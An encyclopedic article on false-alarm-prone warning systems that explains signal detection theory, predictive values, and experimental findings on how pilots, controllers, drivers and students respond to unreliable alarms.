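# False-alarm-prone automation: how unreliable alerts change what operators do

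## Why are so many alarms false, and how can operators respond to them?

False-alarm-prone automation is warning equipment whose mistakes are mostly alarms for conditions that are absent. Aircraft cockpits, nuclear control rooms, cargo scanners and cars with collision warnings can all contain it. The people who study it work mainly in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering concerned with how people operate machines. They want to know what happens to pilots, controllers and drivers who must repeatedly decide whether an alarm is true. Since the mid-1990s they have run experiments on how often and how fast people answer such alarms, what people do while the system is silent, and whether a system that misses some events would serve them better.

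Much of this research starts from a calculation showing that when a dangerous condition is rare, even a very good detector will usually sound more false alarms than true ones.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The simplest alarm system is either sounding or silent, and the condition it monitors is either present or absent, which gives four possible outcomes. When the condition is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When the condition is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real events on which the alarm sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions on which it sounds.

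Behind the alarm lies a continuous measurement, such as a temperature or the strength of a radar echo. Noise disturbs it, so some harmless occasions give high readings and some dangerous ones give low readings. Signal detection theory, a formal method from the 1940s, pictures the readings as two overlapping bell curves, one for occasions with the event and one for occasions without it. The designer picks a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever the reading exceeds it. A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms; a higher one does the reverse. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, or d′. As Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set it out, the two rates are enough to calculate it:

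$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A better sensor raises d′, but moving the threshold leaves it unchanged and only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

An operator sees none of this. The operator hears an alarm and wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. The matching figure for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences during which the condition really is absent. Both depend on the base rate p, the frequency with which the condition occurs at all:

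$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{misses}} = \frac{(1-p)(1-F)}{(1-p)(1-F) + p(1-H)}$$

If a condition occurs on 1 in 1,000 occasions, 100,000 occasions will include 100 real events. A detector with a d′ of about 3.97 would be very capable, since *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a reference table from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, lists anything above 2 as atypical. Three possible thresholds for this detector give the following results.

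| False alarm rate | Hit rate | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | PPV | Silences that hide an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99 | 4,995 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 999 | 5 | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81 | 100 | 19 | 45% | 1 in 5,300 |

At the most lenient setting, the system catches nearly every event, but the operator gets about fifty false alarms for each true one. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% removes about 4,000 false alarms and adds 4 misses, or roughly 1,000 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The next step is a much worse tradeoff, removing 900 false alarms and adding 14 misses, or about 64 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. At that setting, more than half the alarms are still false, and the system misses almost one event in five.

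When the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds of an event before an alarm are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate (H/F), so it is more likely true than false only if the hit rate is more than 999 times the false alarm rate. Because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, the false alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate before true alarms can be as common as false ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), who studied operators' responses to warnings, also note that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because danger is usually so rare.

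A lower base rate can make most alarms false even if the equipment stays the same. At the middle setting in the table, with 95% hits and 1% false alarms, PPV is 91% if the condition occurs on 1 occasion in 10, 49% at 1 in 100, and under 1% at 1 in 10,000. NPV rises as the condition becomes rarer. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied only the base rate to produce alarms with different PPVs. As PPV rose from 0.1 to 0.9, NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

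Proportion correct, the share of all occasions on which the aid is right, is misleading when the events it should detect are rare. If an event occurs on 1 in 1,000 occasions, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time.

### Parasuraman and Riley on disuse

The arithmetic entered the study of automation largely through Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which describes four ways people deal with automation. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is when they rely on it too heavily, so that they stop monitoring or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is when they neglect or underuse it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left running the system, which can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

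False alarms, on their account, are a common cause of disuse, and the trouble often begins with the designer. Someone has to set the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and that person often leaves the base rate out. Signal detection theory shows how large the resulting error can be. Let β be the number of times likelier a reading is when the event is present than when it is absent. The best place for the threshold is the reading at which β equals

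$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}{\text{extra cost of a miss}}$$

where each extra cost is the difference between the error and the correct response. If a designer tunes a system on test cases of which half contain the event, the first factor is 1. In service, with an event on 1 occasion in 1,000, it is 999. The same costs now call for evidence almost a thousand times stronger before the alarm should sound, and a system that keeps its test-bench threshold will flood its operators.

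Ordinary engineering practice can make a detector look good even when most of its alarms are false. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) was written for managers of American defence and homeland-security programmes, who see detectors do well in testing and then disappoint their operators. It describes an imaginary air-cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which hold explosives. The scanner catches 90 of the 100 and sounds on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Its 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate look good to a developer, but neither depends on how rare explosives are. Of the 590 alarms the operator gets, only about 15% are true.

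Fear of misses also leads to false alarms. Designers usually follow a fail-safe approach and keep misses to a minimum, so most decision aids lean towards false alarms (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*). The rarer the hazard, the more false alarms it takes to keep misses low. Designers do not always realise that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the aid's advice (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*).

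Parasuraman worked out the case of car collision warnings in detail. By the mid-1990s engineers had cheap radars, low-noise sensors and accurate algorithms for particular crash types, such as rear-end collisions. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even with this technology only a small proportion of warnings would come before a real collision. Parasuraman and Hancock repeated the calculation in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, the proceedings of a 1998 conference. Although the United States then had more than 6 million road collisions and about 40,000 deaths a year, a collision was rare for any one driver. The event that matters is also a situation that will end in a crash unless the driver acts, which is narrower than being close to the car ahead.

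Their hypothetical detector is far better than the one in the table above, with a d′ of 6, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 99.82%. By the PPV formula, half its warnings are true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and 9% are true at 1 in 10,000. They wrote that for even rarer collisions, the PPV can be "embarrassingly close to 0".

This analysis involved no drivers. Its arithmetic is sound, but its claim that low PPV leads to disuse is based on experience with other technologies, where people ignore alarms or switch them off before finding out whether they were false. Experimenters have since measured this cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. The results depend a good deal on whether operators can check if an alarm is false.

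### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Ignoring an alarm can be a mistake or the right decision. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) count failing to use an aid as disuse only when a rational decision maker, weighing the gains and losses, would have used it (*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory).

For alarms, a little algebra shows where the line falls. Suppose that a check costs C, in money or seconds or attention taken from other work, and that a true event which nobody answers costs L. Suppose too that a check always reveals the truth in time to prevent the loss. Ignoring an alarm then has an expected cost of PPV × L, and checking it costs C. Checking pays only when

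$$\text{PPV} > \frac{C}{L}$$

If leaving an event unanswered is 20 times as bad as making a check, the cutoff is 5%. It is then sensible for an operator to ignore every alarm at the most lenient setting in the table, where PPV is 2%, but ignoring every alarm at the middle setting, where PPV is 9%, is disuse. If leaving an event unanswered is 200 times as bad as making a check, the cutoff drops to 0.5%, and operators should answer alarms at every setting in the table, even the one where 98 in 100 are false.

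This complicates Parasuraman and Riley's diagnosis. A designer who knew the base rate and used the operator's own C and L would have the alarm sound only when the probability of an event, given the evidence, exceeded C/L. Every alarm from such a system would be worth checking, however low the system's PPV. The lenient setting in the table is the best one if an unanswered event is about 3,900 times as bad as a check; the middle setting is best at about 260 times, and the strict one at about 13. So a PPV of 2% does not prove that anyone forgot the base rate, because the designer may have considered misses very harmful.

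Misses and false alarms also affect different people. A manufacturer may have to answer for a collision its system missed, while the driver puts up with the false warnings, so a threshold that suits one can be wrong for the other. Delco's Forewarn, a 1990s product, partly addressed this by letting drivers choose the distances at which it sounded.

Clear cases of disuse occur even when people can see what they stand to lose. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer routine then gave its own verdict. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the routine's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Of those who had learned that the routine was far more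 accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. They earned less on average as a result, so their neglect of the routine was not sensible. But the routine gave a verdict on every slide rather than acting as an alarm, so the result cannot be attributed to false alarms in particular.

In practice, operators rarely know PPV as a number. Manzey and colleagues assume that people form some picture of it from experience, though not of the hit and false alarm rates behind it. They also point out that an operator who can't check alarms should rationally answer every alarm from a given system if its PPV is above the cutoff, and none if it is below. Where the raw data behind the alarm are available, such as a gauge, image or radar track, the operator can also check them before deciding, but this usually takes time from something else. Wiczorek and Meyer attached an explicit penalty to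 checking in an experiment in which students searched blurry images for a target. Students gained 10 points for a correct decision, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for taking a second look. Since a wrong decision left them 20 points worse off than a correct one, a second look that settled the matter was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 10%.

Checking an alarm acts as a second detector, and real threats are much more common among the items it examines than among those the first detector screened. In Cazares's cargo scanner example, the 590 items that set off the first machine go to a second, more elaborate one. Of these, 15% hold explosives, compared with 1% of the original stream. The second machine detects 88 of the 90 bombs and sounds on only 25 harmless items, which raises PPV to 78%. It misses 2 bombs, in addition to the 10 missed by the first machine. An operator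 who looks at the raw data before acting does the second machine's job, so a first-stage alarm with a low PPV can work well as long as someone makes that check.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators must decide what to do both when an alarm sounds and when it is silent, which is most of the time. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes the two responses using a simplified cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. Meyer calls it compliance when the light comes on and the pilot acts as though there is ice, for instance by turning on the carburettor heat. He calls it reliance when the light is off and the pilot assumes there is no ice, and so takes no checks or precautions. A pilot can do either without the other. For example, a pilot who turns on the heat at every warning, but also keeps turning it on when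 the light is off, complies fully and relies very little.

A lit lamp raises the probability of ice from the base rate to PPV, so an ideal operator's compliance should depend on PPV. A dark lamp lowers the probability from the base rate to 1 − NPV, so reliance should depend on NPV. The same cost rule applies when the lamp is dark, so a check is worthwhile only when 1 − NPV exceeds C/L. Lowering the threshold reduces PPV and raises NPV, which would give an ideal pilot less reason to act when the lamp lit and more reason to relax when it stayed dark. Researchers disagree about whether real operators separate compliance and reliance this clearly.

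Meyer and Kuchar work out how an ideal operator should combine an alarm with independent evidence of his or her own. The operator, like the alarm system, needs a threshold for calling something an event, and should lower it after an alarm and raise it during silence. In their example, the operator and the alarm system both have a d′ of 1, events and non-events are equally common, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where the average harmless reading is −0.5 and the average dangerous one is +0.5, an operator working alone should call an event at any reading above −0.69. That threshold should drop to −1.32 after an alarm and rise to 0.31 during silence. The size of the shift depends only on how informative the alarm system is, not on the operator's own skill or the payoffs.

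An alarm can improve an operator's detection only so much. If the operator and the alarm each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, together they reach a d′ of about 1.3 at best. If the alarm's d′ is 0.5, they reach only about 1.08. An operator who gives a weak alarm too much weight can do worse than with no alarm at all.

At the extreme, a warning carries no information because it is as likely to sound without the event as with it. Its PPV equals the base rate, its silence is equally uninformative, and the ideal operator ignores it by using the same threshold whether or not it sounds. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) tested whether people can ignore such warnings. Students performed a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, aided by a two-state warning. Meyer varied the warning's validity and how close it was to the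 thing they were judging. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the warning's validity, but those with worthless warnings kept responding to them until the end of the experiment.

The students gave weight to a worthless warning, whereas disuse predicts that they would ignore it. They were doing a laboratory task and lacked the experience of nuisance alarms that pilots and nurses have, so the result does not show that professionals put up with bad warnings. It does show that people can give an alarm too much weight as well as too little, and that their response depends on more than its PPV. The students found the warning hardest to ignore when Meyer built it into the same display as the information they needed.

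## How do people respond to alarms that are often false?

Most alarms carry some information, and people who work with them tend to respond to some and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, aimed to confirm that the cry-wolf effect exists and to measure it. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Each alarm had low, medium or high urgency, signalled by a green, yellow or red light and a corresponding sound from civilian cockpits.

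About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. A student who matches answers about one alarm in four when a quarter are true. As Manzey and colleagues describe the results, the other 10% or so answered every alarm when 75% were true or none when 25% were, and the students as a whole tended to answer somewhat more often than exact matching would predict.

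People also respond more slowly to unreliable alarms. In the 1995 study by Getty, Swets and colleagues, people responded quickly when the positive predictive value (the proportion of alarms that were true) was 0.39 or higher, and much more slowly when it was 0.25, the lowest value tested.

### Why matching is a poor strategy

Suppose that a share q of alarms is true, that the operator can't tell true alarms from false ones, and that he or she answers a share r of them. The operator is right when answering a true alarm or ignoring a false one, so

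$$\text{share correct} = rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

This total changes linearly with r, at a rate of 2q − 1, so it is again best to answer all alarms or none, in this case all if the PPV is above 0.5 and none if it is below. Matching sets r equal to q, which gives a total of q² + (1 − q)².

| True alarms | Matching | Answering all | Answering none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% correct | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
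| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 25% |

Both errors are equally bad in the table, but matching also isn't the best policy when one error is worse than the other. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and leaving a real event unanswered is 20 times as bad as answering an alarm. If answering an alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, the average loss per alarm is 1 unit for answering every alarm, 5 for answering none, and 4 for matching. The loss from matching is high because the operator ignores three quarters of the real events.

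Answering some alarms and not others can be sensible if the operator has a reason for choosing between them, such as answering the red ones or answering whenever the main task allows. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the doctoral dissertation on the experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both had significant but modest effects on response rates. Some of the students' selectivity may therefore have been sensible, but the small effects suggest that much of it was not.

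A group's average can also look like matching when few individuals match. Manzey and colleagues found this in the simplest of their four experiments, in which 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and flagged some as faulty. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. They knew how accurate the alarms were because they had practised with feedback and then seen a table of the system's hits, misses and false alarms.

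The average response rate rose with PPV, from about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 to nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. But among the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, the cry-wolf effect took two forms. Sixteen students ignored more than 90% of alarms, and another 16 answered some and ignored others, responding to 20% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5. The other three answered nearly all alarms.

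### Pilots

Students in a laboratory don't risk losing a licence or harming passengers if they respond wrongly to an alarm. Bliss and his colleagues also tested pilots, whose responses depended on more than the share of alarms that were true.

*Alarm Reaction Patterns by Pilots as a Function of Reaction Modality* (Bliss, 1997) reports an experiment in which 24 pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks on a computer while alarms sounded, 75% of them true. The pilots answered by pressing keys in one session and by speaking in another. They responded faster by hand but answered more alarms by voice. Because the share of true alarms never varied, the experiment can't show how pilots adjust to less reliable alarms. It does show that the way operators have to answer can change their response rate even when the alarms are equally reliable.

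In *Alarm Relevance and Reliability* (Newlin, Bustamante and Bliss, 2008), 20 commercial pilots flew a simulated round trip between Washington Dulles and Boston Logan and dealt with 20 cabin-pressure alarms, of which 60% or 80% were true. The pilots followed the established procedure at both reliability levels. They responded faster and more often above 25,000 feet, where the alarms were more relevant. Newlin's 2008 master's thesis of the same title reports that the pilots trusted the more reliable system more, even though they responded to both.

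Newlin and colleagues attribute this to training, which leads pilots to answer more alarms than matching would predict. That is plausible, and it would mean that an operator can distrust an alarm and still obey it. But alarms that are true 60% or 80% of the time are reliable compared with most alarms for rare hazards. Answering all of them is the best policy even when missing a real hazard and answering a false alarm are equally bad, and most of Manzey's students did so at a PPV of 0.7 without any professional training. The experiment with pilots does not show whether they would keep following the procedure if nine alarms in ten were false.

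Evidence from actual flights is harder to interpret. In 2003 Bliss counted true, false and missed alarms in aviation incident and accident databases, and Manzey and colleagues cite his work as evidence that inappropriate responses to alarms have led to a significant number of accidents and incidents. These reports can show that crews sometimes ignore true alarms and that the results can be serious, but they can't show how often this happens. Crews may never file a report when they dismiss a false alarm and land normally, or when they respond to a true alarm in time. A hundred reports of ignored true alarms would be far more worrying if 200 true alarms had sounded than if 100,000 had. The ratio of false alarms to misses in the reports is also a poor guide to how alarm systems behave, because a crew notices every false alarm but may learn of a miss only when something goes wrong.

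### When operators can check

Students in the simplest plant experiment had only the alarm to guide them, but in Manzey and colleagues' other three experiments, students could check the raw data before acting.

In one experiment, 80 students could call up an image of the heat distribution in a container, which always showed whether an alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Manzey and colleagues expected students to check mostly at middling PPVs, where an alarm is hardest to judge, and to still ignore alarms that were nearly always false. Instead, students with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 checked almost everything. None of them ignored 90% of alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the later block of trials.

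Better alarms usually lead to better decisions, but here students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only a tenth were true and on 87% when nine tenths were true. Many students in the second group obeyed the alarm without checking and accepted the errors. Ignoring an alarm when a tenth are true carries a 10% risk of being wrong, the same risk as obeying one when nine tenths are true. Students readily risked acting on a false alarm but checked to avoid missing a fault, although the points system penalised both errors equally. The setting may have contributed, since people who imagine themselves in a chemical plant have reason to think a missed fault is worse.

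All this checking took time from the other task. In the conditions with a PPV of 0.5 or less, students who could check placed about 61 correct orders per block, compared with about 75 for those who couldn't. A rough calculation from the scoring rules suggests that checking lost points overall at a PPV of 0.1 but gained them at 0.3. At a PPV of 0.1, a block contained about 42 alarms. Ignoring all of them would have been right 90% of the time, so checking gained only three or four correct decisions, worth about 13 points, while the 14 lost orders, at 1.5 points each, were worth 21. At a PPV of 0.3, checking gained about 12 correct decisions, worth about 47 points, which was well above the 21 lost. These figures are approximate because the number of lost orders is an average over three conditions and comes from comparing different groups of students, but they support Manzey and colleagues' view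 that students with the worst alarms were checking too much.

Students still checked alarms when checking took more work. Another 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a second task had a larger effect. When a further 60 students also had to operate valves to exchange coolant, those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time ignored most of them, and 3 of these 12 students ignored more than 90%. When 30% or 50% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

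The cry-wolf effect that Bliss and colleagues measured arose partly because people had no way to check whether an alarm was true. Access to the raw data largely removes the effect if operators have time to look. But the laboratory check was unusually good because it always gave the right answer. A blurred image or an ambiguous radar track would leave some doubt and make checking less worthwhile.

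### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because controllers can always see the raw data and recordings show what they did before and after each alert. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow.

In their journal article *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They classed 45% as false, with a range from 28% to 58%. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports 497 alerts from five centres, 47% of them false.

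In their journal article, Wickens and colleagues reported no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded more slowly or less often to true alerts, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to ignore the system. Those centres did have more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the conflict alert algorithms needed no substantial change.

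This is the strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, because it comes from professionals handling real traffic. It is also broadly consistent with the plant experiments. Between 42% and 72% of these alerts were true, and at similar PPVs students who could check alarms rarely ignored them. A controller who has already seen the conflict on the radar doesn't depend on the alert, so false alerts can do little harm. The result may not apply to operators who first learn of a problem from the alarm. Even controllers relied more on the alert system and complied with it less when conflicts were harder to visualise.

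The study also compared only a handful of centres, which may have differed in traffic, staffing or local habits as well as in how often alerts were false. And with about 270 true alerts, it couldn't be expected to detect a failure that happens once in a thousand.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, commissioned an analysis after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route and 17 terminal facilities. En-route controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts, and terminal controllers, who handle traffic near airports, did not respond to 44%. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error or deviation. When controllers did act on a conflict,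 they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

Allendoerfer and colleagues found results similar to those of Wickens and colleagues but made the opposite recommendation. They estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances and urged the FAA to make reducing them a top priority. The two teams disagreed partly about what to count. Allendoerfer's nuisance alerts are a much broader class than false alerts, because they include alerts that were correct by the system's own rules but gave the controller no useful information. Allendoerfer and colleagues also worried about workload and interruptions, which can be harmful even if controllers never miss a true alert. The two studies may not be fully independent, since both cover five en-route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

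*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports a more extreme case from West African upper airspace. Three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months of operation, and 313 turned out to be false. In 229 cases the alert involved a single aircraft, typically because radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts gave slightly different positions and the software treated it as two aircraft.

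Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed such alerts before acknowledging them. The other 7 said they simply inhibited them because there were so many. No incident resulted from any of the alerts, and the controllers had other, more accurate warnings. These are self-reports, but they suggest that easy access to the raw data doesn't stop everyone from dismissing alarms when fewer than 1 in 100 are true.

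### Drivers and alarms that make sense

Drivers respond very differently to two systems with the same positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) if they can see why one of them sounded. The experiments with students and pilots don't capture this because they account only for the number of false alarms, not for differences between them.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. One group had no collision warning and another had a perfectly accurate one. The other two groups had systems that sounded 17 times, but only 5 of those alarms (29%) came before an event that required action. For one of these groups, the other 12 alarms came with visible but harmless events, such as a car ahead slowing gently to turn, and Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms. For the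 other group, the 12 alarms sounded 100 metres before or after such events and seemed random. Lees and Lee call only the random kind false alarms, but both kinds are false in the sense that no collision was coming.

Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. That comparison alone proves little, because the unnecessary alarms came with something on the road to brake for. When a real hazard developed later, drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had experienced random alarms slowed less and swerved more. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the random one.

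An alarm that sounds for an understandable reason shows the driver what the system can detect, even if the driver didn't need the warning, whereas an unexplained alarm does not. If this is right, positive predictive value (PPV) alone can't predict how people will respond, and a designer may be able to keep a low threshold if the resulting false alarms make sense to the operator. However, each group had only 16 drivers, and they met false alarms far more often than they would on the road. The groups also didn't differ when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive.

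Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, used dashcam footage instead of a simulator. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched clips of one to five seconds, all containing a hazard, and indicated which side it was on. In the warning block, 80% of the clips came with a beep. Drivers found the hazard faster with a beep than without one, even when the beep came a tenth of a second late, so the warnings could still help when some were mistimed or missing.

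Song and Wolfe then showed 48 other drivers a set of clips, half of which had no hazard, so false alarms were possible. A hazard accompanied 80% of the beeps for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards any faster or more accurately with a beep than in a block without beeps. The 50% group was right to ignore the beeps, since half of all clips contained a hazard and a beep did not make one more likely. The 80% group ignored a useful warning, which looks like disuse.

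False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the rarity of hazards and the task also changed between the two experiments. The viewers in the second experiment also needed little help. They had nothing to do but watch the road, and they located about 93% of hazards correctly. Lees and Lee's distracted drivers, who were scrolling through phrases on a touchscreen, had more to gain from a warning. When a real hazard developed, they released the accelerator sooner with any of the warning systems, including the one whose false alarms seemed random, than with none.

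## Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

A designer who can't get a better detector must still choose whether it will err toward false alarms or misses. If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses only reliance. With misses, operators would then take attention from their other work to keep checking the raw data during silence, while false alarms would disturb that work only when an alarm sounded.

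Meyer's work had implied this independence without quite stating it. In the mid-2000s, a group at the University of Illinois tested it and came to doubt it.

### Drone simulations

In an experiment published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints, search for targets on the ground and watch four gauges for system failures, with an aid that sounded when it detected one. There were ten real failures, and the worst aids added five false alarms or missed five events, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 doctoral dissertation on how people adapt to faulty aids. Schuler reads the results as mostly supporting the independence of compliance and reliance, since false alarms hurt performance on the gauges and misses hurt the other tasks. But Dixon and Wickens later wrote that more misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms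 seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, although the evidence was statistically weak.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of this experiment with 39 student pilots and recorded where they looked. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures. The miss-prone aid missed three and gave one false alarm. The table below shows the share of time pilots spent looking at the gauges during quiet periods. Its other figures come from periods when they were busy inspecting a target.

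| Aid | Time looking at gauges | Delay before first look | Failures detected | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Miss-prone | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

Compliance matched the prediction. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly after an alert as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, and then about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group to respond.

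The results for reliance were less clear. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as those with the perfect aid, and nearly as much as those with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms had made the pilots generally suspicious of the system. But these pilots spent about as much time as the perfect-aid group looking at the window where they searched for targets. The aid had also missed a failure, so it was sensible for them to check the gauges sometimes when it was silent.

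These experiments had low statistical power, so they would often fail to detect a real difference. Each group in the eye-tracking study had about ten pilots, who encountered only three errors of the main type, and the search task gave few chances to measure lost attention.

### The 2007 experiment

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed the next experiment to fix these problems. They described it first in a 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and then in a 2007 journal article. They divided 32 undergraduates into four groups, one with no aid and three with different aids, and gave them two tasks of equal priority. One was to track a moving target with a joystick, which gave a continuous measure of attention. The other was to watch a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

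A bar around the gauge showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave the target value and the permitted deviation. With a target of 5,500 and a deviation of 800, for example, a student had to work out that readings between 4,700 and 6,300 were safe and keep comparing the moving needle with those limits. The drone gauges had used only green and red zones.

Each trial lasted 30 seconds. On half the trials the reading left the safe range 5 to 12 seconds after the start, and stayed outside it until the student pressed a key or the trial ended. False alarms came in the same period. The alert was a synthesised voice saying "one", and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right. Students did 20 practice trials and 80 scored ones. They knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made.

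The aids gave the following results over the 80 scored trials.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 40/72 = 56% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 8/8 = 100% | 40/72 = 56% |

Both faulty aids were right on 48 of 80 trials (60%), but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. A student with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely ignore the gauge until the voice sounded, but then had to check it. With the miss-prone aid, a student could press the key as soon as the voice sounded but had to watch the gauge the rest of the time.

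This design let the researchers test reliance through the tracking task. Anyone who doubts an alert will look away to check it, so poor tracking after an alert is weak evidence about reliance. Dixon and colleagues therefore counted tracking errors only from the start of each trial until a failure or false alarm. During that time the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, and because it never missed a failure, the gauge had to be in the safe range. Students using it should have tracked as well as those with the perfect aid. If they tracked worse, they were probably paying unnecessary attention to the gauge.

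On trials with no failure and no alert, the group with the false-alarm-prone aid had significantly larger tracking errors than the group with the perfect aid. That comparison used only eight trials per student in the false-alarm group, but the pattern was the same when the researchers included the opening seconds of every trial.

On the gauge task, the false-alarm-prone aid was the most harmful.

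| Aid | Students' d′ | Response time | Response time on true-alarm trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | no alarms |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly less accurate and slower than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Students also answered the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as quickly as those of the perfect aid. Misses therefore affected reliance but not compliance, as predicted, while false alarms affected both.

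### Which errors the students made

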